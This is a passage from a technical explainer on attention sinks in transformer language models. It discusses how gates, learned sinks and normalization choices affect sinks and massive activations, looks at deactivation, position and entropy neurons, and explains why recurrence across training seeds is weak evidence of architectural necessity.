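Súkeník and colleagues prove a similar result without this assumption. In their setting, some tokens require an output of zero and others require a copy of an earlier token. When the required output is zero, a token might avoid attending to the sink by attending to tokens whose values cancel out, or to itself if its own value is zero. They rule out both options if the head's outputs span as many dimensions as its inputs and the token vectors are either linearly independent or all on one side of some plane through the origin.

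The researchers report that trained models meet these conditions. In the middle layers of GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B, for example, every token's vector pointed away from the BOS vector, so all the token vectors were on one side. The condition on dimensions is harder to accept in general. A head's output can span at most d_h dimensions (128 in Llama 3.1 8B), far fewer than the residual stream has, so a real head can completely ignore some differences between tokens and perhaps some tokens.

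### Changing the design

If the need for a sink comes from attention weights that must sum to one, a model with another way to close its heads should stop using one. Sun and colleagues trained many versions of a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, changing one design choice at a time:

| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
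| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| A gate for each head, computed from the current residual stream | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Attention layers in place of all MLP layers | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| Extra normalization of each layer's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalization replaced by a curve applied to each coordinate | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Heads with 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
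| Training only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Gates nearly eliminated sinks without affecting perplexity. Qiu and colleagues found the same at a larger scale, with no sink in gated models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. But the result may not hold for every gated model. Fu and colleagues list Qwen3.6 as a gated model, and *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) reports that the model repeatedly enters and leaves sink-like states.

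Dropping the sum-to-one rule may be harder than adding a gate. *Underscoring the Problem* (2026) examines Softpick, a form of attention that can give every token a weight of zero and so needs no sink. Softpick performs almost as well as softmax in small models but falls further behind in larger ones, which its developers attribute to heads that stop working during training. Softmax with a sink may therefore be more practical, though it isn't the only option.

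Training only on later positions reduced the share of heads with a sink from 46 to 13 percent with the same architecture. When Sun and colleagues trained only on positions 2,048 to 6,144, the share fell to 5.8 percent, with a perplexity of 10.0. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when only nearby words matter. The models may still have switched heads off, since some heads may have directed their unneeded attention to other tokens or given the first token less than the threshold for a sink. But a softmax transformer can evidently predict text well with few strong first-token sinks.

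The clearest evidence about neurons comes from the version without MLP layers. It had more heads with a sink than the standard model, so sinks don't require MLP neurons. Its perplexity was somewhat higher, but it still worked as a language model. A transformer can therefore predict text without MLP neurons for position, sinks or deactivation. However, the experiment doesn't show how this model's heads switch on and off, or whether they do so as precisely as heads in a model with MLP neurons.

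### Learned sinks

OpenAI's gpt-oss models use softmax with an extra term in the denominator:

A_ds = exp(S_ds) / (exp(b) + Σ exp(S_dt))

Each head has its own learned number b. It takes up attention as a token with score b would, but it has no value vector, so it adds nothing to the output. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that including b is equivalent to multiplying the output of an ordinary softmax head by sigmoid(L − b), where L is the log-sum-exp of all the token scores. The formula is the same for a head that rests on BOS, with the BOS score in place of b.

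First-token sinks don't always disappear when a model has this substitute. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) added a learned sink to a 10-billion-parameter pilot model. In some heads it took up much of the attention that would otherwise have gone to the first token, but in others it received little and the first token remained a sink. The learned sink also brought no consistent improvement in perplexity, so they left it out of their final design.

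Fu and colleagues describe gpt-oss as having no attention sink, but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found massive activations and attention sinks at BOS in gpt-oss-20b. The sink is easy to overlook because it is stronger in some layers than in others. In half the layers, each token can attend only to nearby tokens, so most tokens can't attend to the first one. *Before Attention Sinks Form* warns that a missing sink in such a layer results from the design rather than from something the model has learned.

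One likely reason the first-token sink survives is that BOS can contribute a vector, which a learned sink can't do. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that gpt-oss still uses BOS to add a fixed vector to the output.

The other reason is that b is the same for every token, so a neuron can't change it the way it can raise the BOS score, which depends on the current token's query. To close a head in gpt-oss without using BOS, a neuron would have to lower the scores of all the other tokens. For example, suppose b is 2 and four tokens each have a score of 1, so the head is 60 percent open. If a neuron lowers all four scores by 3, openness falls to 7 percent. In ordinary softmax without a sink, lowering every score equally wouldn't change the attention weights.

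### Do models with gates or learned sinks have deactivation neurons?

Nobody seems to have looked for them, although gated models would be especially easy to search. Fu and colleagues give the gate of a head in Qwen3-Next as sigmoid(x · w_g), where x is the layer's input at the current token and w_g is a learned vector. A neuron in an earlier layer closes the head if its output weights point against w_g and opens it if they point along w_g. Researchers could therefore compute

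w_out · w_g

for every earlier neuron and compare the results with those for random vectors, much as Gurnee and colleagues did with the BOS key in GPT-2. They wouldn't need to run the model, because w_g is fixed. Models with learned sinks would be harder to search. A score based on the BOS key would miss neurons that close a head by lowering other tokens' scores, and those scores depend on the text.

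Heads in gated models still need something to set their gates, so knowing whether these models have deactivation neurons would be informative. If they did, the neurons would be a general way of controlling heads, with no special connection to BOS or softmax. If they didn't, the neurons might be specific to heads that deactivate by attending to a particular token.

### Pre-normalization and sink neurons

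Most current models normalize each layer's input but add the layer's output to the residual stream without normalizing it. This arrangement, called pre-normalization, lets a layer add an enormous value that stays in the stream until another layer cancels it. In the Llama and Qwen models that Sun and colleagues examined, one or two early layers usually write the massive activations, and a few layers near the end remove them by adding values of the opposite sign.

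Normalizing each layer's output as well reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but hardly changed the share of heads with a sink. Replacing normalization with a bounded function applied to each coordinate separately reduced the largest activation to 153 and raised the share of heads with a sink to 61 percent. Massive activations therefore depend on how the model normalizes its vectors, but sinks don't depend on them.

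This is evidence against Shi and colleagues' argument that massive activations, rather than softmax, cause sinks. They observed that sinks consistently appear in layers after the massive activations, but that order may be typical of pre-normalized models and not necessary. A weaker version of their view could still be right. They also found that the first token's vector points in nearly the same direction in every text, which could be enough to attract attention even if the vector isn't enormously long.

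The result also shows that every model with a first-token sink needs some way to make the first token's key stand out, but not a neuron with an enormous output, like neuron 7890 in Llama 2 7B. In the version without MLP layers, the large values built up gradually over many attention layers. Sun and colleagues saw the same gradual growth when they reduced each MLP layer to a single matrix. A few neurons can produce these values in one step only because Llama's MLP layers amplify certain inputs so strongly and because nothing limits what they add to the residual stream.

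### Position neurons

Transformers need information about word order, as Haviv and colleagues showed with models that had neither a causal mask nor position encoding. But a head that needs only the distance between two tokens can get it from rotary encoding, so a model may not need neurons for absolute position.

Position neurons also vary too much across models for the architecture to force any particular kind. For example, Voita and colleagues found oscillating neurons only in smaller models that had position vectors and had trained for long enough.

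Some position neurons may be just a by-product of training. Deleting a deactivation neuron's contribution changes the attention of a later head, but nobody has shown a comparable effect for position neurons.

### Entropy neurons

A third family, the entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied, adjusts the confidence of a model's predictions through the final layer normalization. In GPT-2 small, these neurons write almost entirely in about 12 of the residual stream's 768 directions, and those 12 have almost no direct effect on the scores of possible next words.

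Their outputs matter because normalization divides the whole stream by its standard deviation. Suppose a neuron adds a vector that is at right angles to the existing stream and three quarters as long. The standard deviation then grows by 25 percent, so the part of the stream that determines the word scores shrinks to 80 percent of its former size. A gap of 4 between the scores of two words becomes 3.2, and the odds in favor of the likelier word fall from 55:1 to 25:1.

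*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) studies a version of GPT-2 medium fine-tuned to work without layer normalization. The same three neurons were still the strongest entropy neurons by their weights, but deleting them no longer affected the model's predictions. The model also became more confident, with the average entropy of its predictions (a measure of uncertainty) falling from 2.86 to 2.53.

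Entropy neurons need normalization to work, but that doesn't mean normalization forces a model to develop them. Even among models with a final normalization, their role varies. The change in normalization scale accounts for about 80 percent of their effect in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 percent in Pythia and Gemma. Models can also adjust confidence in other ways. In Pythia 410M, Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that raise or lower each word's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. These neurons move the prediction toward or away from the overall frequencies of words, which a model can fall back on when it is unsure.

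Entropy neurons and deactivation neurons both work by increasing a total that the architecture divides by. For an entropy neuron, this makes the other components' contributions smaller relative to the residual stream. For a deactivation neuron, it makes the other tokens' attention weights smaller relative to BOS.

### Necessity, artifact or interchangeable parts

Three conclusions about sinks seem to conflict. Ran-Milo concludes that sinks are structurally necessary for tasks in which a softmax head must output zero until a trigger appears. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks and massive activations often occur together as an artifact of the architecture, and that sinks themselves are a learned substitute for a missing gate. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different models implement the same function with different parts, because each part of GPT-2's sink circuit is missing from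 some other model that has a sink.

These views are mostly compatible because they concern different things. A softmax head may need a sink to output exactly zero, even though neither a massive activation nor any particular neuron is needed to create one. The views lead to different predictions about a model whose heads have another way to turn off. If the first-token sink only compensates for the rule that attention weights sum to one, it should disappear in such a model. It almost disappears with gates, but some of it survives with learned sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* cites work that treats the first token as a staging area, where the model stores information to retrieve later. If that is right, a model might keep the sink even when its heads can turn off completely without it.

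### What recurrence can't prove

The evidence above comes from changing the architecture or from proofs. Retraining the same architecture from new random seeds is much less informative, because training can reach the same convenient solution every time even if the architecture allows others.

Finding a certain kind of neuron in all five retrained models would be only weak evidence that the architecture forces it to appear. If the architecture does force it, this result is certain. If the neuron is merely convenient and each training run has a 95 percent chance of producing it, the result still has a 77 percent chance. It therefore favors necessity over convenience by only 1.3 to 1, and the same result in 20 models would favor it by only 2.8 to 1. If training always finds the convenient solution, no number of seeds can show whether the neuron is necessary or just convenient.

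Súkeník and colleagues show how a convenient solution could win every time. Weight decay makes solutions with large weights costly. In their simplest case, where the tokens of a text have vectors at right angles to one another, they compare the costs of a sink and of attending to the current token. For a text with BOS and T other tokens, these are

sink: κ√(T + 1)

current token: κ(T + 1)

where κ is a number large enough to give the chosen token nearly all the attention. With 1,024 tokens in total, the sink costs 32κ and attending to the current token costs 1,024κ. A sink needs only one direction that every query shares, while attending to the current token requires the head to tell all tokens apart. The full comparison also depends on whether the head's output at resting tokens is useful, but the sink remains cheaper in a wide range of cases. Every seed might therefore choose a sink even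 though the other solution would also stop information from moving between tokens.

Setting GPT-2 small's query biases to zero removes more than half of the attention to the first token, so the trained model depends on those biases. But this ablation doesn't show that attention sinks require query biases, since Llama models develop strong sinks without them.

It would be more informative if a kind of neuron failed to recur, since one successful model without it would show that the architecture doesn't force it to appear. But researchers would need to search by function, because neurons with the same effect on a head may respond to different text. To test attention-deactivation neurons directly, they could train a model while preventing its neurons from writing along the off directions of a few later heads. If those heads still learned to switch off at the right moments and the model predicted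 text equally well, deactivation neurons would be convenient but not necessary.
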